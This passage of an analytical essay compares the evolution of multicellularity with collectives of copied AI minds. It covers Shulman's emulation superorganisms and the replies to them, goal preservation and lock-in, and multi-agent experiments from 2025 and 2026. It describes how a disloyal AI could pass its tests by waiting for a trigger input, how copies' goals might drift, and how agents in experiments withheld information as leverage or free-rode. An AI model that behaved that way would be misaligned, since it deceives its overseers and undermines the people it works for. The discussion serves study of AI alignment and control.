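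Suppose one kind of mat holds 10 billion cells and leaves one new mat per cycle, while another holds 6 billion and leaves two. If each kind starts with one mat, the second has 12 billion cells after one cycle and 192 billion after five, while the first still has 10 billion. The cells in the smaller mats look less fit only if we count them before the mats reproduce.

The observations still stand, since the evolved lines did leave more mats with fewer cells in each. Bourrat and colleagues recommend describing such changes as trade-offs between traits. They also propose a different sign that a new kind of organism has evolved, namely that the group escapes a trade-off that limited its single-celled ancestors.

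### Keeping the founding cells separate

The benefit of keeping cheaters depended on not mixing those from different mats. Rose, Hammerschmidt and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-population structure and the evolutionary transition to multicellularity*, compared the 2014 lines with others that the team ran at the same time. In the other lines, the researchers pooled the cheaters from all the surviving mats in a population of eight and used the mixture to start all eight vials of the next stage. Each new mat still grew from a single glue-making cell.

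After ten generations, the pooled lines founded no more new mats than the unevolved lines, but their mats contained more cells. The separate lines showed the reverse pattern. Their gain in new mats was clearer in this analysis than in the 2014 paper, where it was barely statistically significant.

Rose and colleagues attribute the difference to a trade-off that existed before the experiment. Among the 15 unevolved lines, those with denser mats switched less readily between the two types (a correlation of −0.71). When the cheaters from each mat had their own vial, switching readily mattered most. In a pooled vial, their descendants also had to outnumber those of seven other mats, which favoured dense growth. The team's simple computer model with the same trade-off produced the same contrast in 600 simulations.

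Pooling also reduced the differences between groups. If one mat produced its first cheater early, that cheater's descendants could make up most of the mixture and found most of the next eight mats, leaving little variation between groups for selection to act on.

These mats stayed separate, unlike the *Neurospora* colonies that fused, but competition during the stage between mats still changed what evolved. Rose and colleagues suggest that similar competition among single cells may help explain why slime moulds have stayed simple for millions of years. Many animals avoid this competition by keeping their young inside or attached to the parent until they have many cells.

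### A gene that evolved to mutate

The 2014 experiment lasted only ten generations, and its best switch relied on a mutation that also raised the mutation rate elsewhere in the genome. A longer experiment produced a more precise switch. Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025, *Experimental evolution of evolvability*) spent three years making lines of the same bacterium alternate between glue-makers and cheaters. They founded four populations of eight lines with strains from an earlier experiment, and again replaced each line that failed with a survivor.

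Lines with defective DNA repair took over two of the populations. These lines mutated about 300 to 350 times as often as normal throughout the genome. Another population died out at its 48th switch, and the fourth completed 80 switches with a normal overall mutation rate.

Barnett and colleagues traced 548 mutations in 84 genes in this fourth population. Many of the mutational routes left a line with little chance of switching back, for example by destroying the machinery that makes the glue. Over time, most switches came to depend on a single regulatory gene, *pflu0185*, and most mutations in that gene added or removed a copy of a seven-letter DNA sequence. One extra copy disables the gene, which makes the cell produce glue, and losing that copy restores the gene.

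Switches of this kind coincided with a fall in the share of lines that died out per switch, from 26% to 10%. Each added copy makes the next copying error more likely. With five extra copies, the gene gained or lost letters more than 10,000 times as often as in the original strain.

Natural selection cannot plan ahead, but it could build a gene useful mainly for future changes because each step also helped the cell immediately. Mutations that weakened the gene made cells produce glue when glue was useful. Some of the mutations that later restored the gene's effect made the cell read it more often, and by the end the cell was reading it about 30 times as often as at the start. Frequent reading makes copying errors more likely, which eventually led to the first duplication. Lines that inherited the duplication were about five times as likely to survive the next switch as lines with other mutations.

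In a harsher version of the experiment, the researchers started 32 lines from a cell with one extra copy, made the populations 30 times smaller and required a switch every day. All the lines that made their first switch by losing the extra copy died out at the next switch. The survivors had gained copies, and after ten switches they had eight extra copies on average and up to 16.

The mutable gene also seemed to help the bacteria adapt in other ways. Of the switches from glue-maker to cheater that happened through the repeated sequence, 21% came with another mutation, compared with 6% of other switches. Some of these mutations were beneficial. Barnett and colleagues suggest that a line switching early has more time to improve in its new state.

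The Max Planck Society's *Adaptation with foresight* (2025) describes the study as the first experimental evidence that selection can shape genetic systems to improve future evolution. The evidence that this can happen is strong, because the researchers could trace the gene's history mutation by mutation. But this local switch evolved in one of four populations, so we cannot tell how often selection would produce one.

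### How far variation can be harnessed

In both experiments, the useful variation was limited to switching between two states, each of which had a role. The ability to change helped because the same two challenges kept returning. The most refined version confined rapid mutation to one gene, which avoids the harmful mutations that tend to accumulate when the whole genome mutates quickly.

The closest comparison among AI collectives is a group whose members change roles but keep the same goals. Freezing every part of a template would prevent useful role changes, but the bacterial experiment gives little reason to think that unrestricted changes in goals would help.

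Barnett and colleagues also created many of the conditions that made the variation useful. They kept the lines in separate vials, moved the cells at fixed times, and let successful lines replace failed ones. They call these conditions contrived and calculate that all four populations would have died out early without this replacement.

Some of this could happen in a natural setting. Rainey's team was inspired by reeds in a pond, where each mat would need to attach to a reed and a mat that fell would leave space for another. *Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages* presents this as an example of ecological scaffolding, in which the surroundings keep groups separate and enable them to reproduce before they can manage either themselves. Rose and colleagues suggest that groups might no longer need the scaffold once they had evolved boundaries of their own. But the team's model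 of the life cycle, in *Eco-Evolutionary Feedback and the Tuning of Proto-Developmental Life Cycles*, leaves open how common such conditions are in nature.

The best natural parallel is in disease-causing bacteria, where selection between lineages happens without an experimenter. Many carry short repeated DNA sequences that make particular genes mutate easily, often genes that affect how the cell interacts with its host. The immune system attacks whatever form it has learned to recognise, and only a few cells may pass from one host to the next, so lineages that change too slowly die out.

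## Collectives of copied minds

A honeybee colony raises each worker from an egg, and its workers differ genetically. A mind running as software could be copied as an adult, and each copy would begin with the same skills, memories and goals. In 2010 Shulman worked out what this might mean for cheating and competition, and other writers have since disputed or extended his conclusions. Nobody has built the kind of mind he describes, so the debate depends on reasoning and on comparisons with firms, states and animals.

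### How Shulman's superorganisms would work

An emulation is a computer model detailed enough to reproduce the behaviour of a particular human brain. Shulman calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (Shulman, 2010), a seminar abstract, extends the idea to intelligent software in general and compares such groups to social insects and multicellular bodies.

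Operators start with a saved emulation, the template, and make copies of it. They test the copies' loyalties through long psychological examinations, staged situations and direct observation of the running software. Because no copy would remember another's trials, operators could tempt a thousand fresh copies in a thousand different ways, whereas an employer can tempt a job candidate only once or twice before the candidate suspects a test.

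Once a template passes testing, the operators can copy it as often as they like, and every copy starts with the tested motives. To keep the copies' values from drifting apart, Shulman suggests deleting each copy after a limited time and replacing it with a fresh copy of the same template. Unlike germline sequestration, this would also remove changed members from the living collective.

How often to replace them depends on the job. Suppose that each copy has a chance q of drifting on any given day and that copies live for T days. On average, about qT/2 of the members have then drifted. If q is 1 in 10,000, a collective of a million copies contains about 50 drifted members if it replaces them daily, and about 5,000 if it replaces them every 100 days. But each fresh copy has to learn the details of its job again. If this takes L days, and if a drifted copy costs the collective h times what a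 loyal copy produces, the share of output lost is roughly

L/T + hqT/2

The loss is smallest when the lifespan T is √(2L/hq). If learning takes one day and a drifted copy does 100 times as much damage as a loyal copy does good, the best lifespan is about 14 days, and the collective loses about 14% of its output. If a drifted copy does as much damage as a loyal copy does good, the best lifespan is about 141 days and the loss is 1.4%. Replacement therefore wastes more output in jobs that need long experience than in jobs that a copy can learn quickly.

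For longer jobs, Shulman suggests saving a new snapshot after a copy has learned what it needs, and making further copies from that. Those copies would all inherit any drift that happened before the snapshot. The formula also assumes that drifted copies act alone. A drifted copy that could make more of itself would behave like a cancer cell, and its descendants could escape a replacement schedule that covered only the copies the operators knew about.

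Members also have to accept deletion. Shulman thinks several outlooks, some of which people already hold, could make them willing. Some people believe that a person survives if someone with the same memories and character carries on. Shulman cites a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer that the person dies. Someone who thinks the person survives might see being deleted and replaced with a copy made the night before as no worse than forgetting a night of drinking. Shulman acknowledges that the survey did not ask about two copies that exist at the same time. Other emulations might accept deletion as a soldier accepts death for a country.

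Training could strengthen this attitude, and even a fairly selfish emulation might want its copies to have it. Suppose an emulation, A, cares only about its own future selves and makes two copies, B and C. If A cares about them equally, A does best if B and C each care about the other as much as about themselves.

Shared goals could also partly replace legal enforcement. If a company spends heavily on training an unusually productive emulation and the copies then multiply as much as they can, their wages fall to the cost of running them, and the company cannot recover what it spent. Patents and copyrights would help only if courts could stop piracy, which would be enormously profitable if emulations did most of the work in the economy. Members of a superorganism would refrain from making extra copies because these would reduce the collective's income, but this would not stop an outsider from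 stealing a copy and altering its goals.

### Markets, war and the pressure to change

Shulman expects such groups to win in markets because they could use copying and deletion more freely than emulations that want to survive could. Human productivity varies greatly with tiredness, boredom and distraction. A superorganism could save an emulation when it is most productive, start a copy from that state whenever a short task arose, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman estimates that this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take under an hour.

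He thinks better training would matter more, because its gains accumulate from one template to the next. A superorganism could teach thousands or millions of copies in different ways and keep whatever worked best. Some of the methods it discovered would work only on copies of the same mind, which would increase its lead over less closely related groups.

Even a modest productivity lead could let a superorganism price out its competitors. Suppose computing time costs 50 cents an hour and an emulation earns a dollar in that hour. Anyone who can make copies gains by making more, which lowers wages and raises the price of computing until the two are equal, say at 80 cents. A superorganism whose members are 10% more productive can then pay up to 88 cents. If it bids the price above 80 cents, other emulations that live on their wages can no longer afford to run.

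A government could forbid all this, but Shulman doubts that a ban would last. He suggests that an economy run by emulations might double every few weeks, so a country that allowed superorganisms could soon overtake the others economically and militarily.

He imagines two powers that each have weapons of mass destruction. Either could destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. Individuals who want to live would face a 90% chance of death if their side attacked. A superorganism could treat the same loss much like its everyday deletions, because it could rebuild its hardware with captured resources and restore its members from templates. A population reduced to a tenth needs fewer than four doublings to recover.

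The example assumes that the templates and enough industry to rebuild would survive. If they did, the threat of retaliation would do little to restrain a superorganism, although it restrains governments that care about their citizens' lives.

Shulman also thinks superorganisms could help end this competition. Suppose two states distrust each other, and each staffs its government with copies of its own template. They could form inspection teams with members from both sides, running inside a program whose code anyone can check. Any member could warn the outside world of a violation. The teams' messages would be short and public, to prevent hidden codes, and regular resets would keep inspectors from taking military secrets home. With enough such agreements, many superorganisms could unite under one world authority.

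Until that happened, competition would threaten their goals. If a small gain in productivity allows a superorganism to expand enormously and a small lag can ruin it, each has a strong reason to experiment with its own software. Some changes might raise productivity but risk insanity or altered values. Shulman warns that competition could force every superorganism to adopt such changes, and that the eventual population might seem worthless to earlier generations of humans and emulations. He therefore recommends shaping the character of early emulations through careful selection and testing.

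This warning weakens the link between stable goals and success, because competition could reward synchrony without goal fidelity.

### Hanson's reply

Robin Hanson answered on Overcoming Bias in October 2011. He accepts that coordination can bring huge gains, especially in war, but doubts that shared values are the best way to get them. Even members with identical values can coordinate badly. For instance, two loyal copies may each assume the other has ordered a spare part.

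Hanson also points out that successful systems in biology and human organisations often enforce shared values and loyalty on a small scale but achieve much less of either on a large one. Values are more uniform within a brain than within a family, and more uniform within a firm than within a nation. This pattern is weaker evidence about software, because no firm or nation has been able to test one member and copy it a million times. But the supercolonies of Argentine ants support his doubt that large groups need closely aligned interests.

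Hanson's next objection is that values may be hard to separate from everything else in a large mind. He takes Shulman to assume that a mind's values fit in a small file, which every part of a large system could store as easily as it could store different values. Hanson thinks parts that adapt to different circumstances may change their values as they learn, and that finding and correcting these changes could take a lot of work. For example, a copy that spends a year negotiating contracts may come to press harder for small gains. Its inspectors would have to judge whether it had learned to negotiate or had begun to want something else.

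Frequent replacement from one template would avoid this problem, but Hanson expects it to reduce innovation. Copies that adapt to different jobs may acquire skills that are hard to merge back into a single mind. The best all-round emulation may also be much worse at each job than the best specialist. Suppose an all-rounder produces 70 units of output at any job, while a specialist produces 100 at its own. A firm of specialists then produces 43% more per worker than a firm with one template. A single template would be better only if the benefit of shared values exceeded that. A superorganism could keep a separate template for each job and test each one for the same goals. That would recover much of the lost output but multiply the amount of testing.

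Hanson suspects that selecting for extreme loyalty would also weaken other abilities, such as mental agility, because genetic and cultural evolution have already adapted human minds to loyal teams.

He argues that property rights, contracts and trade would provide most of Shulman's gains more cheaply. Farmers have long gone hungry if they could not produce enough from their land, and more efficient farmers have often replaced them. An emulation could agree before its creation to start with certain resources and to end when it could no longer pay to keep running. This would require some selection for minds that accept such terms peacefully, but less than for minds devoted to a superorganism. Emulations would need property rights anyway to protect them from theft or enslavement by copies of other minds, and extending those rights to copies of the same mind would cost little more.

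This part of the reply is stronger for markets than for war. Contracts work when someone can enforce them, and no court could reliably stop one nuclear power from attacking another. Shulman's case for superorganisms is most persuasive where agreements can't be enforced, while Hanson's is most persuasive inside a country that already enforces them.

Hanson concludes that Shulman has shown at most that organisations of emulations might be somewhat larger than human ones. He expects the workers who do a given range of tasks to be copies of one highly trained emulation, which would make it a little easier for them to agree on values. In *Cooperate or Specialize* he adds that modern economies have given up the close cooperation of family clans for flexibility and specialisation. He likewise expects firms and cities of emulations to be wary of clans of copies, which might favour their own members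 and fill jobs with poorly matched workers.

The two writers disagree much less about copying and deletion. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes a world in which whole teams of emulations are usually copied together, and most emulations are temporary copies that end after a short task.

### Copies and the size of firms

Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, extends the argument from brain emulations to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any work a person can. Large firms can spread fixed costs over more sales, but they also have more people to coordinate. Ten people form 45 pairs and a hundred people form 4,950, so the opportunities for misunderstanding and conflict grow much faster than the workforce. Dai argues that firms stop growing when the costs of coordination offset the savings from size.

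Many of the costs arise because people want different things. If every worker were a copy of one AGI that aimed to do what the chief executive wanted, nearly all these costs would disappear. Two monopolies in different industries could then merge and supply each other at cost instead of adding a profit margin at each stage. Dai sees no efficiency reason why copies of one AGI should not run the whole economy. He thinks a country might put all its productive resources under one AGI and outcompete those that refused.

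One objection is that shared goals do not give everyone the same information. Employees of a large company may want it to succeed and still struggle to understand a plan that involves thousands of people. Passing the whole plan to every copy would also take time and computing power. A giant firm could reduce this problem by letting its divisions run almost as separate companies, with a central office that steps in only when cooperation would be worthwhile. But it would then lose some of the discipline of competition among suppliers, particularly if each division became the only supplier of its product.

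The argument also wouldn't apply to a firm built from many specialised AI services, each trained for a different task, because their goals might conflict. Antitrust laws could also prevent the mergers. Competition between countries might weaken those laws, but a country with a less efficient economy usually survives unless it loses a war.

Dwarkesh Patel describes such companies in more detail in *What fully automated firms will look like*, though he gives himself only a 25% chance of being roughly right. A firm could train one excellent engineer and run a million copies. With the training cost spread over that many copies, the firm could afford to make the engineer an expert in many fields. It could also copy a team whose members work well together. Copies of the chief executive could replace the middle managers and apply one strategy to every product and negotiation.

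Patel's account answers part of Hanson's point about specialisation. He imagines a central AI that sends out smaller, specialised copies and then absorbs what they learn, through summaries, shared internal representations or direct changes to its own parameters. If this worked, a collective could delete its specialists without losing their discoveries. But a change in a working copy's goals could then reach the template by the same route as a new skill, much as a mutation in a coral's stem cells can reach its sperm.

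Patel thinks copying would also let firms evolve. Human firms seldom reproduce their success, because their culture depends on particular people. An automated firm could copy itself, and the most successful versions could found the next generation. This would resemble the bacterial experiment in which successful lines replaced failed ones.

He does not expect one company to take over the entire economy, because a firm's internal plans need the external test of profits and losses, and a company that grew too large could lose touch with what customers want. Patel adds that conflict over goals might move to the top of the firm, since the AI chief executive would know almost everything and the human shareholders almost nothing.

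Cheaper communication could also help small firms. Ronald Coase, the economist whose theory Patel uses, explained that companies exist because arranging every task through the market is costly. If AI makes it easier to find suppliers, write contracts with them and check their work, firms have less reason to do everything themselves. The size of firms then depends on whether AI lowers the cost of coordinating within a firm more than the cost of trading with others.

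### Mind cancer and the reach of a collective

In *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (December 2025), Millidge asks why no ancient empire came to rule the world. Conquest could sustain itself, because new land supplied the resources to raise more troops. But a pharaoh had to send a general who might want to be pharaoh himself, and appoint officials who might keep the taxes they collected. Millidge thinks such problems are what limit the size of states. An AI could instead send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it.

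Millidge compares what might follow to the origin of multicellular bodies, which made far larger organisms possible. A human mind has to deal with almost anything that happens to it, but minds inside a larger mind could specialise as liver cells do, since the rest of the system would supply whatever they lacked. He also considers a looser arrangement, in which minds join for a purpose and then separate, as slime mould amoebae do.

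Such a mind would have a problem like cancer, because some of its members might begin to reproduce for their own benefit. Alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue their intended goals, would then be the collective's defence against this. Millidge offers this as speculation and does not develop it far.

Suppose that, as in the multistage model of cancer, a member becomes a cheater only after several separate safeguards fail, each with a chance of 1%. With three safeguards, a collective of a million members would have about one cheater, and a collective of a billion would have about 1,000. Two more safeguards would reduce the expected number in the larger collective to about 0.1. These figures assume that members and safeguards fail independently. Mutations strike different cells at random, but copies of one template share its weaknesses, so one misleading argument or malicious input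 could affect them all at once.

Distance sets another limit. A mind spread around a star might be several light-minutes across, so it could complete only about one thought every few minutes. The nearest star system, Alpha Centauri, is more than four light-years away, so the answer to a question sent there would take more than eight years to arrive. A collective that wanted to settle there would have to send successors that could act without supervision.

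Millidge argues that the rate at which such successors diverge would determine how far a collective with coherent values could extend. If a collective expected its distant successors to end up with unrelated goals, it would gain nothing by sending them. Their goals would be at risk of drifting once they arrived and had to learn about their new surroundings without timely correction from home. The journey need not cause drift, since a dormant system can store its goals exactly.

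Millidge's talk gives less support to the idea that one collective would defeat all others. When one species becomes very common, its competitors gain by evolving ways to exploit its weaknesses, which helps maintain diversity in nature. A huge population of identical minds would give rivals the same incentive. He still thinks that over a long enough time everything might merge into one mind, because that merger would be irreversible.

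A collective that grew by merger would find it harder to keep its original goals. Other minds would join voluntarily only if the combined mind gave some weight to what they already valued. The collective could therefore attract more members by compromising, but its goals would change as it grew. Even if the bargain served the original goals, the collective would not have preserved them.

### Preserving goals in digital form

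In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that an institution run by AGI systems could preserve detailed goals for millions of years and perhaps much longer. Computers store information as discrete digits, so an error is a clear change that a system can detect and repair. The simplest method is to keep several copies and take the majority value of each digit. If each copy of a digit has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the majority of three is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001%.

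The same approach works for long calculations. A system can divide the work into parts, run each part on several machines and pass on the most common result. To keep the overall chance of error constant, a calculation of w steps needs a total amount of work proportional to

w log w

Going from a million steps to a trillion only doubles the overhead per step. A fire or an earthquake could damage many copies at once, but a system could store others elsewhere. This would nearly eliminate random copying errors, the usual source of new cheaters among genes and cells.

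Exact storage does not guarantee stable goals. Finnveden and colleagues explain that error correction does not prevent changes that occur when a system works properly and learns something new. If an AI's goals are spread through its habits of thought, as human values seem to be, new experience could alter them. Even a clearly written goal depends on concepts whose meaning may change. A system told to preserve democracy might follow the instruction faithfully while its idea of democracy shifted.

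They propose several ways for an institution to control this drift. For a difficult case, it could start fresh copies of the original system, give them the evidence in different orders and compare their judgments. Less experienced copies could supervise more experienced ones, so that a researcher's copy would have to approve each new design before anyone used it. Several copies could also vote on a decision. Voting would remove random drift, but if the same experience pushed all the copies the same way, the majority would drift too.

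They also examine how a disloyal system might pass its tests. If the testers are at least as capable as the system, they can notice any flaw that would reveal the test. But they cannot simulate some situations. For example, nobody may be able to find the factors of a certain very large number, though anyone given the factors can check them by multiplying. A disloyal system could behave perfectly until it received those factors. The institution could watch the system closely whenever it met an unfamiliar input, or examine its internal computations for signs of the plan.

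A very cautious institution could go further and forbid research, or even new technology, that might lead its systems to reconsider their goals. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift it wanted to remove. But they are discussing an institution that already dominates the world, which could use slow and expensive safeguards because it could suppress less careful rivals. Their argument shows how a dominant institution might keep its goals, but it gives much less reason to think that keeping them would help a collective become dominant.

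Tomasik, in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, is more doubtful. He thinks advanced AI may resemble a society of many interacting parts, with no single statement of its goals. Its overall goals would then depend on the balance among those parts and change with it. Software might also drift faster than people do, because an operator could quickly rewrite an AI's goals or its entire design. Human brains change slowly over generations and remain broadly similar, which probably helps explain why some values appear in every culture.

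Repeated self-improvement could also damage an AI's goals. Tomasik quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who argues that an AI is practically certain to go wrong over a billion changes to itself if each has an independent chance of failure. The arithmetic is the same as for mutations in a dividing germline. If each change has a one-in-a-billion chance of damaging the goals, the goals have about a 37% chance of surviving a billion changes. If the chance is one in a million, they have practically none. Yudkowsky proposes an AI that proves each change correct before making it. Tomasik suspects that this would be extremely hard with learning systems whose inner workings people can barely interpret, and that the ability to learn without limit may conflict with giving such proofs. Competing AIs may also have to improve quickly and accept less reliable preservation of their goals.

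But Tomasik also argues that goal preservation might prevail over a long enough period, even if it is hard to achieve. A system that reliably preserves its goals tends to stay that way, while a system whose goals drift keeps changing until it happens to reach such a state. By then, he adds, the preserved goals might be almost completely alien to people today.

Even if each system's goals stayed fixed, the goals of the whole population could still change. In a passage that Tomasik quotes, Hanson allows that designers might protect an AI's values by keeping them small, separate and stored in several places. He still expects values to drift, because competition would change how much influence each AI had. If two collectives began with equal resources and one grew by 10% a year while the other grew by 5%, the faster one would hold about 91% of the total after 50 years, even if neither changed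 its goals.

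## Groups of AI agents in 2025 and 2026

Nobody can yet test Shulman's proposal, but AI developers already run many copies of one system at once. The copies are language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text. They become agents when an operator gives them a task and tools, such as a web browser. Experiments on groups of these agents are relevant to the first two steps of the argument about AI, that stable goals mean fewer cheaters and that fewer cheaters allow larger scale.

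### Same weights, different behaviour

Copies of a language model have identical weights, the numbers its developers set by training. But an agent's behaviour also depends on its context, the text it works from, which includes its instructions, messages from other agents and any record of its earlier work. Copies with different contexts can behave very differently, and not necessarily in ways that help the group.

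In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) had small models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players score 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector scores 5 and its partner 0. Gemma-2 and Qwen3-8B cooperated in every round under neutral instructions, but never cooperated when the instructions described the player as self-interested. Some models also responded to changes that carried no information. For example, reversing the order of the two listed actions cut Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points.

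Memory can have a similar effect. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how much of a game's history six models could see. In a prisoner's dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 87% of the time with no history, 99% with one round, 59% with ten and 25% with 80. The other five models stayed above 93% throughout, so a long memory does not always weaken cooperation. Where it does, copies that have worked for different lengths of time will behave differently, which is another reason to replace them often.

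Identical instructions do not guarantee cooperation either. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten copies of one model the same goal, to maximise the group's total revenue. Each agent held some of 100 pieces of information and always had two tasks, each of which required four pieces. Agents could ask one another for missing pieces, and they lost nothing by sending them because the sender kept a copy. A simple program that requested pieces, sent them and submitted tasks at every opportunity completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

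The table shows the output of five of the eight models as a share of that maximum. With automatic requests, software asked for all missing pieces, so a shortfall should mean that agents failed to send them. With automatic sending, software answered every request, so a shortfall should mean that agents asked badly or submitted late.

| Model | Normal play | Automatic requests | Automatic sending |
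|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

OpenAI's o3 could evidently do the tasks, but its copies did not share enough information. In 39% of the private notes that o3 agents wrote before acting, they planned to withhold information or use it as leverage. One agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote no such notes. A model's notes may not reveal the causes of its behaviour, but these notes fit what the agents did.

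The evidence that o3-mini was unwilling to share is weaker. It answered about 95% of requests in normal play, and its output fell when software made the requests automatically. The number of automatic requests may have overwhelmed it, in which case the test measured more than willingness to share.

The agents that withheld information gained nothing by it, so they were not cheaters in the biological sense, but the group still lost most of its output as a result. Ten copies that each try to get a good deal for themselves share a goal only in the sense that two copies that each want their own survival do.

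A small payment helped where the shared instruction had failed. When Yadav and colleagues paid agents a bonus worth 10% of a task for each piece they sent, o3's output nearly tripled, to about half the maximum. Spelling out the best procedure raised it by 83%. The effect of the bonus gives some support to Hanson's view that incentives can partly replace shared values.

### What happens as teams grow

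The largest controlled comparison of team structures is by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They ran 260 combinations of model, task set and structure. A single agent served as the baseline for four kinds of team:

- Independent agents worked alone, and a program joined their answers without checking them.
- Centralised teams had a coordinator that assigned the work and checked it.
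- Decentralised teams discussed the problem as equals.
- Hybrid teams had a coordinator and also let members talk to one another.

Each team had to share roughly the computing budget that the single agent had to itself.

On average, teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent, but results varied widely by task. Centralised teams did 81% better on financial analysis, where one agent can read company filings while another follows the news. All four kinds of team did 39% to 70% worse on planning in the game Minecraft, because each step depends on the one before. Teams split a three-step crafting job among a researcher, an inventory checker and a crafter, and used up their budget on messages.

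Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tend to make results worse once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of the tasks. The exact threshold is uncertain because the statistical model behind it explained only about 37% of the variation in results it had not been fitted to, but the direction of the effect is better supported. *PACE* (2026), a review of such comparisons, describes several others that matched budgets and reached similar conclusions. In one, Tran and Kiela found that a single agent equalled or beat a group that debated its answers. In another, which covered 23 models, debate often did no better than a simple majority vote.

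By a measure that Kim and colleagues took from records of the agents' work, errors grew 17.2-fold in independent teams, 7.8-fold in decentralised ones and 4.4-fold in centralised ones. Final failure rates differed much less. Independent teams failed on 63% of tasks, about 1.2 times as often as single agents, which failed on 53%. Centralised teams failed on 54%.

The checking in these teams caught honest mistakes, so a collective whose members all had the same goals would still need it. Getting rid of cheaters would remove only part of the work of supervision. One coordinator was enough because the teams were small, with at most nine agents. A bumblebee queen can likewise police her workers alone in a small nest.

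Kim and colleagues fitted a formula for the number of turns, or rounds of reasoning and reply, that a team of n agents takes:

2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

This gives about 24 turns for three agents and 157 for ten, so a team a little over three times as large would take almost seven times as many turns. The figure for ten is an extrapolation, but it shows why a fixed budget runs out quickly as teams grow. They conclude that beyond three or four members, each agent has too little left for its own reasoning.

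A growing collective would not normally have a fixed budget, however, since each new copy would come with computing power of its own. The important question is then whether total output keeps rising, even if output per member falls. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) compares teams of agents with networks of computers, for which engineers have long had scaling laws. The best known is Amdahl's law. If a share p of a job can be split among n workers and the rest must be done in sequence, the job goes faster by a factor of

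1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

If 90% of a job can be split among agents, ten agents finish it 5.3 times as fast as one, and no number of agents can finish it more than ten times as fast, whatever their goals.

When researchers assigned the work in advance, teams of agents sped up much as such laws predict. Teams that had to organise themselves ran into conflicting versions of shared work, heavy message traffic and delays from slow members.

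Other studies in 2026 found similar limits. *COOP²* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored about 15% lower with six agents than with three when the agents could not communicate, because they competed for the same resources. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) gave teams of one to seven agents a memory of past tasks. Larger teams generally did better and always cost more, but with one model, a team of three did better than a team of five. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams built web applications, and each agent had the least text to process when there were about eight agents.

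These results weaken the second step of the argument but do not refute it. Teams of fewer than ten agents already reach limits that have little to do with cheating, such as duplicated work and tasks that cannot be divided. Shared goals would help a collective grow only where conflict is the main obstacle. The experiments cannot show whether conflict becomes the main obstacle among thousands of agents.

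### Free-riding and punishment

Economists use public-goods games to study cheating in groups. Each player can pay into a common pot, which grows and is then shared equally. The group does best if everyone pays, but each player does best by letting the others pay. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of one model played 15 rounds of such a game. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and joined either a group that allowed rewards and punishments or one that did not. The researchers multiplied each group's pot by 1.6 before sharing it out. The instructions explained the rules but gave the agents no goal.

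If all seven agents join the group with punishments and one contributes nothing, that agent keeps 20 tokens and loses only 20 × 1.6 / 7, or about 4.6, from its share of the pot, so it gains about 15.4. An agent can spend one token on punishment to take three from its target. If each of the other six spent a single token, the free-rider would lose 18 and come out behind, so enforcement took little from each agent when all of them shared it.

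Four models that answer without a long stage of reasoning, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, never contributed 5 tokens or fewer, the threshold for free-riding. Llama contributed 18.7 on average, about as much as people did in the experiment that the researchers had copied. Among models trained to reason at length before answering, o1-mini contributed 5 tokens or fewer 69% of the time and o1-preview 51%, though the researchers could afford only one run of o1-preview. In explaining its choice, o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing maximised its own payoff.

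Most of these models date from 2024, and reasoning does not always have this effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons at length, cooperated best of the eight models in the information-sharing game. The two experiments also tested different things, because Yadav and colleagues gave their agents a common goal, while Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let theirs find their own.

Even the cooperative groups did little policing. People in the original experiment gave 1.66 punishments for every reward, while no model gave more than 0.88, and GPT-4o did not punish at all. A reward takes one token from the giver and adds one to the receiver, so it does not increase the group's total. Cooperation among these models probably came more from habits acquired in training than from the threat of punishment. Those habits would do little to protect a group against a copy that had lost them.

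When agents do punish, it may backfire. Bin Tareaf ran a similar game with groups of four, and the option to punish lowered final contributions in four of the nine models for which the comparison was possible. Agents bought punishment in almost every run, and the models that spent the most on it saw the largest falls. Two models never punished, and their contributions did not change. Punishment may also have had less to correct than in human groups, where contributions usually fall over the rounds. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), a working draft, tested six sizes of the model Qwen 2.5 in a public-goods game, and contributions held steady or rose at every size. Bin Tareaf tested small models that anyone can download, so stronger models might punish more sensibly.

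Agents do not seem to invent peer policing readily either. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents discussed which rules their group should adopt. In 30 runs, no group proposed that members pay to punish one another. Whenever they proposed penalties, a central authority would apply them. An evolutionary search for good rules did produce one with peer punishment.

Honeybee workers police each other because workers that did so left more copies of their genes. No comparable selection has shaped these agents, so their poor policing is not surprising. An operator could write the rules for them, or select for agents that enforce rules well. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what copies do by default than of how well an AI collective designed to suppress cheaters could do so.

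### Traits that pass between related models

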